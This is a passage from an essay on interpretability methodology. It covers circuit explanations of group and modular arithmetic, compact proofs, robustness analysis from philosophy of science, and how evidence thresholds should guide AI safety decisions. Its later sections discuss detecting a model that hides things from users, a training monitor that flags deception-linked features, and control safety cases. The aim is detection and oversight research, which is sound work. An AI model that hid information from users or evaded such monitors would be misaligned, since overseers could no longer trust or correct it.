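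The combined explanation also accounts for the strange result of replacing ReLU with the absolute value. ReLU(t) equals half of t plus half of |t|, and the contributions from t cancel out in the full circuit. The replacement therefore roughly doubles the neurons' contribution to the scores, which makes the network more confident in answers it already gets right.

It also explains why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one that also uses 4 × 4 matrices, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The standard representation needs a set of at least 5 vectors and the other needs at least 10, so their circuits need at least 25 and 100 of the network's 128 neurons, respectively.

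Wu and colleagues kept what each team had observed but changed both algorithms, replacing the explanation of how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had left the multiplication step as a black box, and the coset account had left many of the weights undetermined.

### A proof as the judge

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into compact proofs, a method that Gross and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024. A program receives the network's weights and an explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is wrong. The program works in four steps:

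1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which the right answer beats every other answer in the idealized network.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can shift that margin.
4. Count the questions for which the margin is larger than this limit.

If the right answer wins by 10 points and the scores can shift the margin by at most 3, the real network must also be right. If they could shift it by 12, the network may still be right, but the program can't guarantee it.

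Running the network on all 14,400 questions gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, so an explanation is useful only if it makes the proof faster while keeping the guarantee high. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the method as a way to measure two explanatory virtues, accuracy and simplicity. The joined account makes the proof much faster because it implies that the score depends only on how z differs from the right answer, so one run of the idealized network gives the margin for every question.

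| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run all questions | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| Joined account, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Joined account, the 55 networks it fits | 91.7% | not reported separately |

The joined account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and almost no accuracy for the 45 it didn't fit. Some of the networks it didn't fit had a vector a that varied between neurons, and these also tended to have higher loss and larger weights. Others were missing some pairs of vectors. The account did worse on another group, the even shuffles of five cards, where it didn't fit 78% of the networks.

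A guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, even though a high guarantee is strong evidence for one. Wu and colleagues wrote the programs for both their own account and the rival coset account, and they acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic when they turned the coset account into a program. A defender of that account might find a better program. They made some allowances for the coset account, such as training networks without the bias term, which Stander and colleagues hadn't explained, but the guarantee stayed at 0%.

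The 0.75 seconds also leaves out the search for the explanation. Wu and colleagues ran that search several times for each network and kept the version with the best guarantee. This makes the method slower than the table suggests, but the guarantee is no less trustworthy, since it holds for any explanation. For larger models, the main obstacle is that researchers have had to write such proofs by hand, according to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026).

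### Later work on groups

Later work supports the joined account. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) studies networks that combine a whole sequence of group members, and credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two earlier accounts. In its own solution, each neuron uses a matrix of rank one, which two vectors are enough to specify. The paper describes this property as essentially equivalent to Wu and colleagues' main claim.

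*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training leads each neuron to a single irreducible representation, with rank-one matrices and a fixed relation between input and output weights. The proof covers any finite group, but it assumes that neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU and that training includes every question. It confirms only part of the joined account, because it doesn't establish that the vectors form the small sets that produce cosets. No one knows in advance which representations a given network will learn, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that they vary with the random seed.

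In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tried to join several explanations of how networks add modulo n by treating them as special cases of one algorithm. Two of these explanations, the clock and the pizza, place the numbers around a circle, but the clock adds the two angles while the pizza adds the two points as vectors (*On the geometry and topology of representations*, 2025).

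The general account resembles finding a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. McCracken and colleagues argue that each neuron similarly narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on some circle, and that the network finds the answer where these groups overlap. They call the groups approximate cosets because n can be prime.

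The combined explanation adds to the two it joins, because it predicts that the number of different circles grows only with the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for both clocks and pizzas, and for networks without attention. The prediction doesn't hold for networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which use about n/2 circles.

The general account doesn't determine whether a particular network contains a clock or a pizza. An experiment can, by keeping the sum fixed and varying the inputs. For example, 5 + 5 and 2 + 8 both make 10, and the clock gives an equally strong signal for both. But on a circle of 12 numbers, 2 and 8 are on opposite sides, so the pizza's vectors cancel and it gives no signal for 2 + 8. A network with pizzas therefore needs several circles.

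### Arithmetic in language models

Researchers have proposed three accounts of how language models add ordinary numbers:

- Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They argue that the models add by rotating around these circles.
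- Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result between 150 and 180, and each raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern.
- Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes parallel pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is around 92, while another works out that it ends in 5.

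The two explanations are compatible in many respects. The last-digit pathway needs the information carried by the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, and the estimate could come from the line or the circle that repeats every 100. Finding the answer also requires both pathways, because many sums end in 5 and many lie near 92, but the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The helix and the heuristics may be parts of one explanation, with the heuristics describing in more detail how a model reads the helix. Suppose a neuron receives cos(2π(s − 5)/10), where s is the sum, and fires only when that value is above 0.9. It will fire exactly when the sum ends in 5, so a researcher who looked only at that neuron would report a heuristic about last digits.

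The real disagreement is whether the model first computes a single representation of the sum, which later neurons then read. In the helix account, it does. If the heuristics are independent, many neurons could instead respond directly to patterns in the two inputs. To test this, researchers could shift the middle-layer representation of the sum forward by 7 on the line and on every circle. If later neurons all read it, the answer should rise by 7 for every kind of sum. If many respond directly to the inputs, they will keep supporting the original answer.

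Another experiment would test whether the two pathways combine as Anthropic describes. For 36 + 59, researchers could change the last-digit signal from 5 to 4 and lower the estimate by 20. The first change alone should give 94, the second alone 75, and both together 74. An explanation of only one pathway doesn't predict 74.

Both experiments should use the same model. The helix and the heuristics were both found in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so either is a good candidate, but Claude 3.5 Haiku may add differently.

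### Explanations that each cover some inputs

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) developed a method for joining explanations in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small on two simple tasks, one of which was to add three numbers. One algorithm for this adds the first two numbers and then the third, while others start with a different pair. No single algorithm matched the network on all inputs, but using different algorithms for different inputs described it more accurately.

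The method trades off the share of inputs that the combined explanation covers against its interchange intervention accuracy. Suppose an explanation predicts 70% of swaps correctly across all inputs, but 95% if it leaves out the hardest 40% of inputs. The second version is more faithful but covers only 60% of inputs. Pîslar and colleagues let researchers choose the accuracy they require, then look for the combination that covers the most inputs.

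Researchers who combine two algorithms risk assigning each input to whichever one fits it, which would make the combined explanation impossible to refute. They can avoid this by finding a rule that sorts inputs without using the swap results, and then testing the rule on new inputs. They should also swap activations between inputs assigned to different algorithms. Neither algorithm alone predicts the result of such a swap, so if the combined explanation predicts it correctly, that would be good evidence that the network switches between them.

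### Two models of the atomic nucleus

Physicists faced a similar conflict over the atomic nucleus. The liquid-drop model treats the nucleus as a drop of fluid, in which protons and neutrons interact strongly with their neighbours. It predicts roughly how much energy holds a nucleus together and explains why a heavy one can split. The shell model treats each proton or neutron as moving almost independently in a force field that all of them create. It explains why nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons, such as 50 or 82, are unusually stable, which the liquid-drop model doesn't predict.

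Physicists use more than 30 models of the atomic nucleus, and many contradict each other about basic matters, such as whether the particles move independently. Margaret Morrison (2011), in *One Phenomenon, Many Models*, argued that these models do not together give us knowledge of the nucleus. Calling each model right from its own perspective still leaves us without an account of what the nucleus is like. Morrison contrasts this with the study of turbulence, where different models can complement each other.

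In *Perspectival Modeling* (2018) and later in *Perspectival Realism* (2022), Michela Massimi replies that the objection assumes every model is meant to describe how the nucleus actually is. Massimi thinks many models instead help scientists explore what is possible. Physicists could use the liquid-drop model to reason about how a nucleus might split without believing that it is a fluid, and models with conflicting assumptions could together narrow down the possibilities.

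This is a good defence of using conflicting models during research. It helps less when someone has to say what a particular network does, because a list of possible mechanisms doesn't answer that question. Researchers who study networks can also check many of the assumptions directly by measuring the activations.

In the early 1950s, Aage Bohr and Ben Mottelson built on an idea of James Rainwater's to develop a collective model that joined parts of both nuclear models. Individual particles move in a shared force field, as in the shell model, but the field can change shape, vibrate and rotate as a whole, somewhat like a drop. The field's shape and the particles' motion affect each other.

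The collective model passes the test for a real combination. A nucleus shaped like a rugby ball can rotate, and its rotational energy should be proportional to I(I + 1), where I measures the amount of rotation and takes the values 0, 2, 4 and so on. The second rotating state (I = 4) should therefore have 20/6, or about 3.33, times the energy of the first (I = 2). In uranium-238 the first state has an energy of about 45 keV (thousand electronvolts), so the second should have about 150 keV. The measured value is about 148 keV. Neither a spherical drop nor particles moving independently in a spherical field would produce this pattern.

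Bohr and Mottelson gave up one model's assumption that the particles collide constantly, as in an ordinary liquid, and the other's assumption that the force field has a fixed, spherical shape. Morrison's objection therefore still applies to anyone who accepts both original models as literally true, and to the many nuclear models that nobody has joined.

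## What agreement between methods is worth

Researchers often defend an explanation of a network by noting that several methods support it. For example, a probe might decode a repeated name in the prompt from some attention heads, a sparse autoencoder might have a feature for that name in the same layer, and patching the heads might change the model's answer. How much this agreement strengthens the explanation depends on why the methods agree. Biologists and philosophers have argued about this since the 1960s under the name "robustness analysis".

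### Independent lies

A realistic model of several species evolving together might need 100 simultaneous equations. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, pointed out that biologists could neither measure all the quantities in such a model nor solve it. They have to use simpler models, which are partly false, so any result might come from the false parts. Levins proposed using several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all lead to the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

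One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. The claim follows from a model with two kinds of environment and from one with a continuous range of environments. Both models ignore genetics, so Levins added a third model with a single gene, which also supported the claim.

Levins also gave an example of agreement that means little. In a standard model of population growth, a population of size x changes at the rate

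rx(K − x)/K,

where r is the growth rate of a small population and K is the number of animals the environment can support. The model implies that species with a high r have smaller populations on average, and so does a model with many predators and prey. But in both models a high r also makes a population crash faster when it is too large, which may be false of real animals. The result is also fragile. If outside predators remove animals at the rate px, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, it is 500 for r = 0.2 and 800 for r = 0.5.

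### What false models can show

In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement among models, known as robustness, isn't evidence about the world. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, quotes their complaint that robustness "lacks proper definition". Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, summarizes their main argument as follows. If all the models imply a result and we know that one of the models is true, then the result is true. If we know that all the models are false, or don't know whether any is true, their agreement proves nothing, and scientists usually know that their simplified models are false.

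Levins replied that such models are partly true. Each combines a shared core C with its own simplifications V₁, V₂ and so on. If every combination implies the result R, then

C and (V₁ or V₂ or V₃ …) ⇒ R.

If the list of simplifications covers every reasonable alternative, R follows from C alone. If it covers only some, the more varied the simplifications are, the more confident we can be that R follows from C. This answers the objection, but it means that agreement supports only the link between C and R. Scientists still need observations to find out whether C is true.

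Michael Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006) describes the procedure in four steps:

1. Check whether several models give the same result.
2. Find the structure they share that produces it.
3. State the link as a conditional: other things being equal, a system with this structure will show this result.
4. Vary the assumptions further to learn when the link fails.

The standard example is the Volterra principle, which says that a poison that kills both predators and prey will leave more prey and fewer predators. In the simplest model, the average number of prey is m/(ab) and of predators r/a, where r is the prey's growth rate, m the predators' death rate, a the rate at which predators catch prey, and b the number of new predators per prey eaten. With r = 0.5, m = 0.2, a = 0.01 and b = 0.5, there are 40 prey and 50 predators. A poison that kills both at a rate of 0.1 lowers r to 0.4 and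 raises m to 0.3, which gives 60 prey and 40 predators. Biologists have derived the same principle from models with other simplifications. Whether the pests in a particular field follow it depends on whether they have the structure the models share.

### When the lies are not independent

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) extended the idea from models to measurements, experiments and the senses. In Wimsatt's version, scientists use several independent processes, look for what stays the same in the results, find out how far the agreement goes, and explain any disagreements.

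Wimsatt used a calculation to show why independence matters. If each of m independent derivations has a probability p of being wrong, the probability that all of them are wrong is pᵐ. With three derivations and p = 0.2, it is 0.008. But in a chain of reasoning every step has to be right, so a three-step chain with the same error rate per step succeeds only 0.8³ = 51% of the time.

The calculation fails if the derivations share an error. Wimsatt's main example is a controversy about group selection, natural selection acting on whole groups. Michael Wade surveyed 12 mathematical models, and almost all implied that group selection rarely matters. But in Wade's own experiments with flour beetles, group selection was strong enough to overwhelm selection on individuals.

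Wade found that the models shared five unrealistic assumptions. Every model made at least three, and five models made all five. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how often they produce new groups. Each assumption by itself made group selection look weaker. The modellers included supporters of group selection as well as sceptics, so they weren't simply building in the answer they wanted. Wimsatt blames a shared habit of treating groups as mere collections of individuals.

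IQ tests are another of Wimsatt's examples. Test makers chose questions for newer tests partly because the results matched those of older ones, so the tests were bound to agree. A researcher who tuned a circuit-search method until it recovered the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found would make the same mistake by counting its output as new support for those heads.

Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, think such problems are normal. They argue that modellers in biology and economics rarely have models independent enough for robustness analysis to confirm anything, and that a robust result doesn't identify a causal mechanism. They think robustness analysis helps scientists discover hypotheses but doesn't confirm them. That seems right for models that keep most of their false assumptions, but it is less convincing for experiments, where scientists can often change whatever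 they suspect is causing an error.

### Ruling out a rival explanation

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He saw the same motion with other kinds of pollen and with powdered minerals. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion persisted. In 1905 Albert Einstein attributed it to moving molecules in the liquid, and Jean Perrin cited the variety of experiments as evidence for this explanation.

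The experiments with pollen and powdered rock were not independent in Wimsatt's sense. They shared the water, the microscope and much else, so a fault in one would probably affect the other. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, concludes that independence is the wrong requirement. The rock experiment was valuable because it ruled out the rival explanation that something alive in the pollen caused the motion. A new method can therefore be valuable even if it is very similar to the old one, as long as the difference lets it rule out a rival explanation.

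Schupbach states this with a measure of how well a hypothesis h explains a result e:

ℰ(e, h) = [P(h | e) − P(h | not e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not e)]

P(h | e) is the probability of hypothesis h if result e occurs. The measure runs from −1 to 1. If h has a probability of 0.6 when the result occurs and 0.2 when it doesn't, the measure is (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. Suppose a favoured hypothesis and a rival both explain the earlier agreement. A new method that gives a positive result helps if the favoured hypothesis strongly explains that result and the rival strongly explains a negative one (both values close to 1).

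Ruling out a rival hypothesis supports the favoured one more when the rival was plausible to begin with. Suppose earlier experiments leave the favoured hypothesis with a probability of 0.3, the rival with 0.5 and all others with 0.2. A positive result in the next experiment is certain under the favoured hypothesis, impossible under the rival and 50% likely under the others. A positive result then raises the favoured hypothesis to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. If the rival had started at 0.05 and the others at 0.65, the same result would raise it only to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.325) = 0.48.

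### Models and experiments

Schupbach claims that this account covers models as well as experiments. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts the account for Brown's case but not for many models. If molecules push the pollen around, that explains what Brown saw. But suppose several computer models predict that a vaccine will wipe out a disease. The vaccine's real effect can't explain their predictions unless we also assume that the models are adequate, and not just by luck.

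Harris thinks this assumption causes trouble when models contradict each other. The philosopher Eric Winsberg had argued that climate scientists could support an estimate of global warming by changing how a model represents clouds and getting the same answer. Harris replies with a dilemma:

- If the choice of cloud scheme matters, at most one of two incompatible schemes can be adequate other than by luck, so "both models are adequate" has a probability of zero.
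- If the choice doesn't matter, the two models are bound to agree, so their agreement rules nothing out.

According to Harris, a scientist who doesn't know whether it matters is still in one of these two situations, so Schupbach's account still doesn't apply.

That last step seems too quick. A scientist who is unsure whether the schemes matter can give some probability to both models being adequate and some to the first scheme having produced the result by itself. A second model that agrees then makes it less likely that the result is an artefact of the first scheme. But Harris is right that agreement among models is evidence about the world only if we have some reason to think the models are adequate.

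Harris also describes a case where agreement helps even though no common explanation is available. A detective knows that exactly one person in a room witnessed a murder, and everyone in the room names the same suspect. If the witness is honest, that suspect must be guilty. Suppose there are five people and five equally likely suspects, and those who saw nothing guess at random. The probability that the suspect is guilty is 0.36 after one person names the suspect, 0.68 after three and 1 after all five. Orzack and Sober allowed for this case, in which we know that one of the sources is right, but interpretability researchers rarely know that about their methods.

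Interpretability researchers can find agreement between experiments or between simplified models. Patching is an experiment on the network itself, so a claim about the network can directly explain the result. A sparse autoencoder is a simplified model of the network's activations. If two autoencoders both contain a feature for deception, their agreement counts as evidence about the network only if we have reason to think the features match something the network uses.

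### An invented example

In this invented example, a claim about a network has a prior probability of 0.2, so its odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Each of three methods gives a positive result for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If their errors are independent, each positive result multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Three positive results bring the odds to 0.25 × 4³ = 16, a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94.

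Now add a 15% chance that the methods share a fault that makes all of them give a positive result, whether or not the claim is true. The probability of n positive results out of n is then

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.8ⁿ if the claim is true,
0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2ⁿ if the claim is false.

For one method, these are 0.83 and 0.32. Their ratio is 2.59, which raises the odds to 0.65 and the probability to 0.39. For three methods they are 0.585 and 0.157, and the probability is only 0.48.

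| Positive results, none negative | Probability of the claim, independent errors | Probability of the claim, possible shared fault | Probability that the fault is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

Adding more methods of this kind can't solve the problem, because the fault affects them all at once and gives a false claim at least a 15% chance of passing every one. Even if the methods made no other errors, the ratio couldn't exceed 1/0.15, or about 6.7, and the probability of the claim couldn't exceed 0.625.

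With these less accurate methods, the probability peaks at 0.49 and then falls. If the claim were true and the fault were absent, ten methods that each miss 20% of true claims would all be positive only 11% of the time, so perfect agreement among that many methods is mostly evidence of the fault.

After three positive results, a researcher has better options than trying a fourth method with the same weakness. A positive result from that method would lower the probability to 0.45, while one from an equally accurate method that can't have the fault would raise it to 0.79. The researcher could also test the original three methods on a claim known to be false. If any of them gives a negative result, the fault is absent and the probability returns to 0.94.

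A network with random weights can serve as this kind of control, but only for faults that would also show up in that network. For example, it would expose a probe that reads the answer from the input words, but it might not expose a poor choice of input pairs.

### Criteria for explanation methods

In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) turn robustness analysis into criteria for methods that explain AI models. The methods they discuss explain a decision by its inputs. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that mattered, while LIME and SHAP score each input feature. Researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare these with, so Schuster and Boge ask whether the methods are consistent.

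In simplified notation, let z and w be two cases, each consisting of an input and the model's output. A(z) is one method's explanation of case z, and B(z) is another's.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Two methods agree on the same case | d(A(z), φ(B(z))) < ε |
| Two methods differ on different cases | if d′(z, w) > γ, then d(A(z), φ(B(w))) > ε′ |
| Each method treats similar cases alike | if d′(z, w) < α, then d(A(z), A(w)) < δ |
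| Each method treats different cases differently | if d′(z, w) > α′, then d(A(z), A(w)) > δ′ |

The function d measures how far apart two explanations are, and d′ measures how far apart two cases are. The function φ translates one method's explanations into the other's format, for example by turning feature scores into a heatmap. The Greek letters on the right of each inequality are tolerances, which researchers choose to suit the context. Similar formulas compare explanations of whole models instead of single cases.

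Suppose two methods score the three words of a sentence as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). If d is the sum of the absolute differences, the distance is 0.2, which is within a tolerance of 0.3. But if the second method gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for every sentence, the agreement is worthless. The requirement that different cases get different explanations rules out such a method. Because different cases sometimes have the same explanation, Schuster and Boge also offer a looser version, which allows near-identical explanations of very different cases as long as they are rare.

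Some researchers recommend checking each method alone before comparing methods, and popular methods often fail these checks. Some saliency maps change when every pixel shifts by the same amount, even though the prediction stays the same. Researchers have also found nearly identical saliency maps for two completely different predictions, and similar maps for trained and untrained networks. In some studies, LIME and SHAP rarely agreed with each other.

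Schuster and Boge regard their criteria as necessary but not sufficient for trusting an explanation. They acknowledge that their study is purely conceptual, and that the evidence they cite shows only that failing the criteria makes an explanation less trustworthy. Nobody has yet measured how strongly meeting the criteria correlates with being correct. They suggest measuring this on benchmarks where researchers already know the correct explanation.

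Two methods can agree without either one explaining the network. For example, two methods that only trace the outlines of objects in a picture would agree with each other, give different results for different pictures, and barely react to noise, even though neither uses the network. Only comparing their results across different networks would reveal this.

The criteria also need some adjustment for mechanistic explanations. A circuit for the indirect object task should stay the same when "Mary and John" becomes "Anna and Tom", so d′ has to measure differences between tasks, not between words. Schuster and Boge allow this, but researchers then need some idea of which cases share a mechanism before they can apply the test. Similar inputs can also have different mechanisms, which would make an accurate method look unstable.

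### Assumptions that interpretability methods share

Researchers could use a probe, a sparse autoencoder, patching or attribution to support the claim that a network uses a certain property of the input at a certain layer. Attribution estimates a component's effect on the output from gradients, without intervening. Each of these methods supports the claim only under certain assumptions.

| Assumption | Probe | Sparse autoencoder | Patching | Attribution |
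|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs separate this property from others that usually accompany it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A direction in the activations represents the property | If the probe is linear | Yes | If researchers patch directions | If it scores directions or features |
| The network uses the information that its activations contain | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Replacing activations doesn't activate unusual pathways | No | No | Yes | Yes, since it estimates the effect of a replacement |
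| The effect of a tiny change predicts that of a large one | No | No | No | Yes |

The assumption about inputs is the most dangerous because all four methods make it. With the input pairs that misled Mueller and colleagues about the "carry the one" variable, a probe and attribution could have produced the same error as patching, which was to identify the tens digit as the carry. This is a shared fault like the one in the invented example. Testing with random pairs revealed it, which a fourth method applied to the original pairs wouldn't have done.

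Whether two methods check each other therefore depends on which errors their agreement rules out.

| What agrees | What the agreement helps rule out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution and patching on the same inputs | A poor gradient estimate | The inputs, or a pathway that is normally dormant |
| A linear probe and an autoencoder on the same layer | A direction that exists only because of the probe's labels | The network may not use the information |
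| An autoencoder and attribution applied to its features | Features with no effect on the output | Anything the autoencoder missed or blended |
| A probe and patching of whole components | Information that the network never uses | The inputs, if both methods use the same ones |
| Patching and an analysis of the weights | A dormant or disconnected pathway | How much the pathway matters on ordinary inputs |
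| Patching on two differently built sets of inputs | A property that accompanied the right one in only one set | Errors that patching makes on any input |

The last three rows offer the strongest checks. Patching and attribution are less independent than they look, because attribution mostly estimates what patching measures. Their agreement mainly shows that the estimate is good. Patching on two sets of inputs can rule out a much more serious error, even though it uses the same method twice. As Schupbach's account implies, how many ways two tests differ matters less than whether they differ where the suspected fault lies.

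Analyzing the weights, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, is especially useful because it doesn't depend on a choice of inputs. It is harder in large models, where many components read from and write to the same place.

Researchers can also make agreement more informative by comparing numbers. Perrin pointed to thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. A shared fault could easily make all thirteen methods suggest that molecules exist, but it is much less likely to make them all give the same number. Similarly, two methods that both identify the S-Inhibition Heads give stronger support if they also predict the same change in the logit difference.

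### What disagreement shows

Schuster and Boge conclude that if two methods are each stable but contradict each other, we can't trust either explanation. This is a sensible starting point, but only if both methods are used for the same purpose, and probes and patches often aren't.

When two methods answer the same question and disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Any method can miss a true claim. Patching can fail because other heads take over, as the Backup Name Mover Heads do in GPT-2 small. A linear probe can fail because the network represents the property non-linearly, and an autoencoder can fail because its dictionary never learned the feature. A single negative result is therefore weaker evidence against a claim than it may seem.

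In the invented example, two positive results and one negative give the claim a probability of 0.50. That is far below the 0.94 that three positive results gave with independent errors, but slightly above the 0.48 they gave with a possible shared fault. The negative result counts against the claim, but it also rules out the shared fault, which would have made all three methods positive. A real fault seldom guarantees positive results, but the example shows why researchers should report negative results along with positive ones.

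Disagreement can also identify the source of an error. Early electron microscope images of bacteria showed bag-shaped structures called mesosomes. They appeared with some sample preparations but not others, and biologists concluded that the preparation had created them. Similarly, Yavuz's two ways of replacing the activations of the 12 neurons for capital cities gave different results, which revealed that the network relied on the neurons' constant output. Researchers could make similar use of Mahale's finding that analysis settings change the claims about a circuit by changing one setting at a time to see which one reverses the claim.

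The best next experiment is one where the possible reasons for the disagreement predict different results. Suppose a probe finds the repeated name in a group of heads, but ablating the group barely changes the answer. Either the network doesn't use this information, or other heads compensate for the ablation. A researcher can ablate the group again while holding all later heads at their original activations, so that none of them can compensate. If the answer still barely changes, the researcher should check whether the group affects the output directly or only through those later heads, because holding them fixed also blocks any effect that normally passes through them.

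## When agreement is enough for a safety decision

Developers often have to decide what to do with a model before researchers have settled how it works. Suppose a probe and a sparse autoencoder both suggest that a model is hiding something from its users. That may be enough evidence to justify reading more of the model's transcripts, but not retraining it.

An explanation can support at least four decisions, including opening an investigation and delaying a release. Both of these rely on the claim that a harmful mechanism is present, but a mistaken delay usually does much more harm than a mistaken investigation.

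| Decision | Claim it relies on | Loss if the claim is false | Loss from ignoring the claim if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an investigation | A harmful mechanism is present | Some wasted work | The problem goes unnoticed |
| Choose a fix | This mechanism causes the harmful behaviour | The fix fails or hides the problem | Developers use a cruder fix |
| Delay a release | A harmful mechanism is present | Users wait for a safe model | Users get a harmful model |
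| Approve a release | No harmful mechanism is present | Users get a harmful model | Users wait for a safe model |

### How the cost of error sets the standard of evidence

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence to accept that a drug's toxic ingredient is below a lethal amount than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

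Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to someone else. Heather Douglas answered in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that the consequences of error matter before anyone calculates a probability. Her main example is research on whether dioxin causes cancer, in which pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Someone has to decide how to classify the borderline slides, and each policy makes one kind of error more likely.

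Interpretability researchers make similar choices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a training monitor that flagged a transcript if a feature linked to deception or other unwanted behaviour was more active than in 99% of a reference set. A lower cutoff would have caught more bad behaviour but given reviewers more false alarms, so the choice of 99% reflects a view about whether missed behaviour or false alarms are worse.

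Douglas also argues that the consequences of an error can affect how much evidence we demand, but aren't evidence themselves. A developer who would lose money from a delay has no extra reason to believe that the model is safe.

A simple rule makes the argument exact. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, a the loss from relying on it if it is false, and b the loss from not relying on it if it is true. The expected loss is (1 − p)a if we rely on the claim and pb if we don't. Relying on it is better when (1 − p)a is smaller than pb, which means

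p > a/(a + b)

If the two losses are equal, the claim only has to be more likely true than false, since a/(a + b) is 0.5. If relying on a false claim is 99 times as bad, so that a = 99b, the probability has to be above 0.99. The threshold for an investigation can be very low. If missing a real problem is 19 times as bad as a wasted investigation, a probability above 0.05 is enough.

In the invented example about agreement, a claim supported by three positive results had a probability of 0.94 if the methods' errors were independent and 0.48 if the methods might share a fault. Either probability is high enough to justify an investigation. For a safety decision, only 0.94 is high enough when the losses are equal, and neither is when a = 99b.

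The rule also implies that delaying a release should require much less evidence than approving one. If approval requires a probability above 99% that no harmful mechanism is present, the developer should delay whenever there is at least a 1% chance that one is present.

The rule has limits. Nobody knows a and b exactly, and a developer can often gather more evidence or release a model to a few users instead of choosing between approval and delay. A developer that counts only its own losses will also set the threshold too low, because it bears most of the losses from a delay, while other people may suffer much of the harm from a bad release. Finally, p has to be the probability that the claim is true. Mahale's proposed rule for regulatory filings instead uses the share of analysis settings that agree, which can be high even if the claim is false.

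### Claims of presence and claims of absence

A single confirmed example can show that a mechanism is present, but to show that no harmful mechanism exists, researchers have to rule out every such mechanism on every input the model might receive. A method that finds nothing may have missed a mechanism that was inactive on the test inputs, or one that produces a kind of behaviour nobody thought to look for.

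In a second invented example, a model has a 10% chance of having a harmful mechanism, and 30% of harmful mechanisms are undetectable by any of the methods. If the mechanism is detectable, each method detects it half the time. If there is no mechanism, or it is undetectable, each method still raises an alarm 5% of the time. Apart from the shared blind spot, the methods' errors are independent.

| Number of methods | Probability of a harmful mechanism if all methods report one | Probability of a harmful mechanism if none does |
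|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 89% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 99% | 4.3% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 3.2% |

If three methods all find a mechanism, its presence can be almost certain. But if ten methods find nothing, there is still a 3.2% chance that a harmful mechanism is present, and more methods of this kind would never bring the chance below that. With a = 99b, the developer couldn't approve the release at that risk. Without the blind spot, three negative results would lower the chance to 1.6%, and ten to about 0.02%.

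Researchers need to know what their methods miss before treating the methods' agreement as evidence that a mechanism is absent. Positive results can also be wrong, but researchers can test a reported mechanism directly, for example by intervening on it, whereas a negative result gives them nothing specific to test.

A developer can sometimes argue that a model is safe without proving that it has no bad intentions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case (a structured argument that a risk is acceptably low) that don't require this proof. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't cause the harm. In a control case, the developer argues that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it.

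### Tests with a known answer

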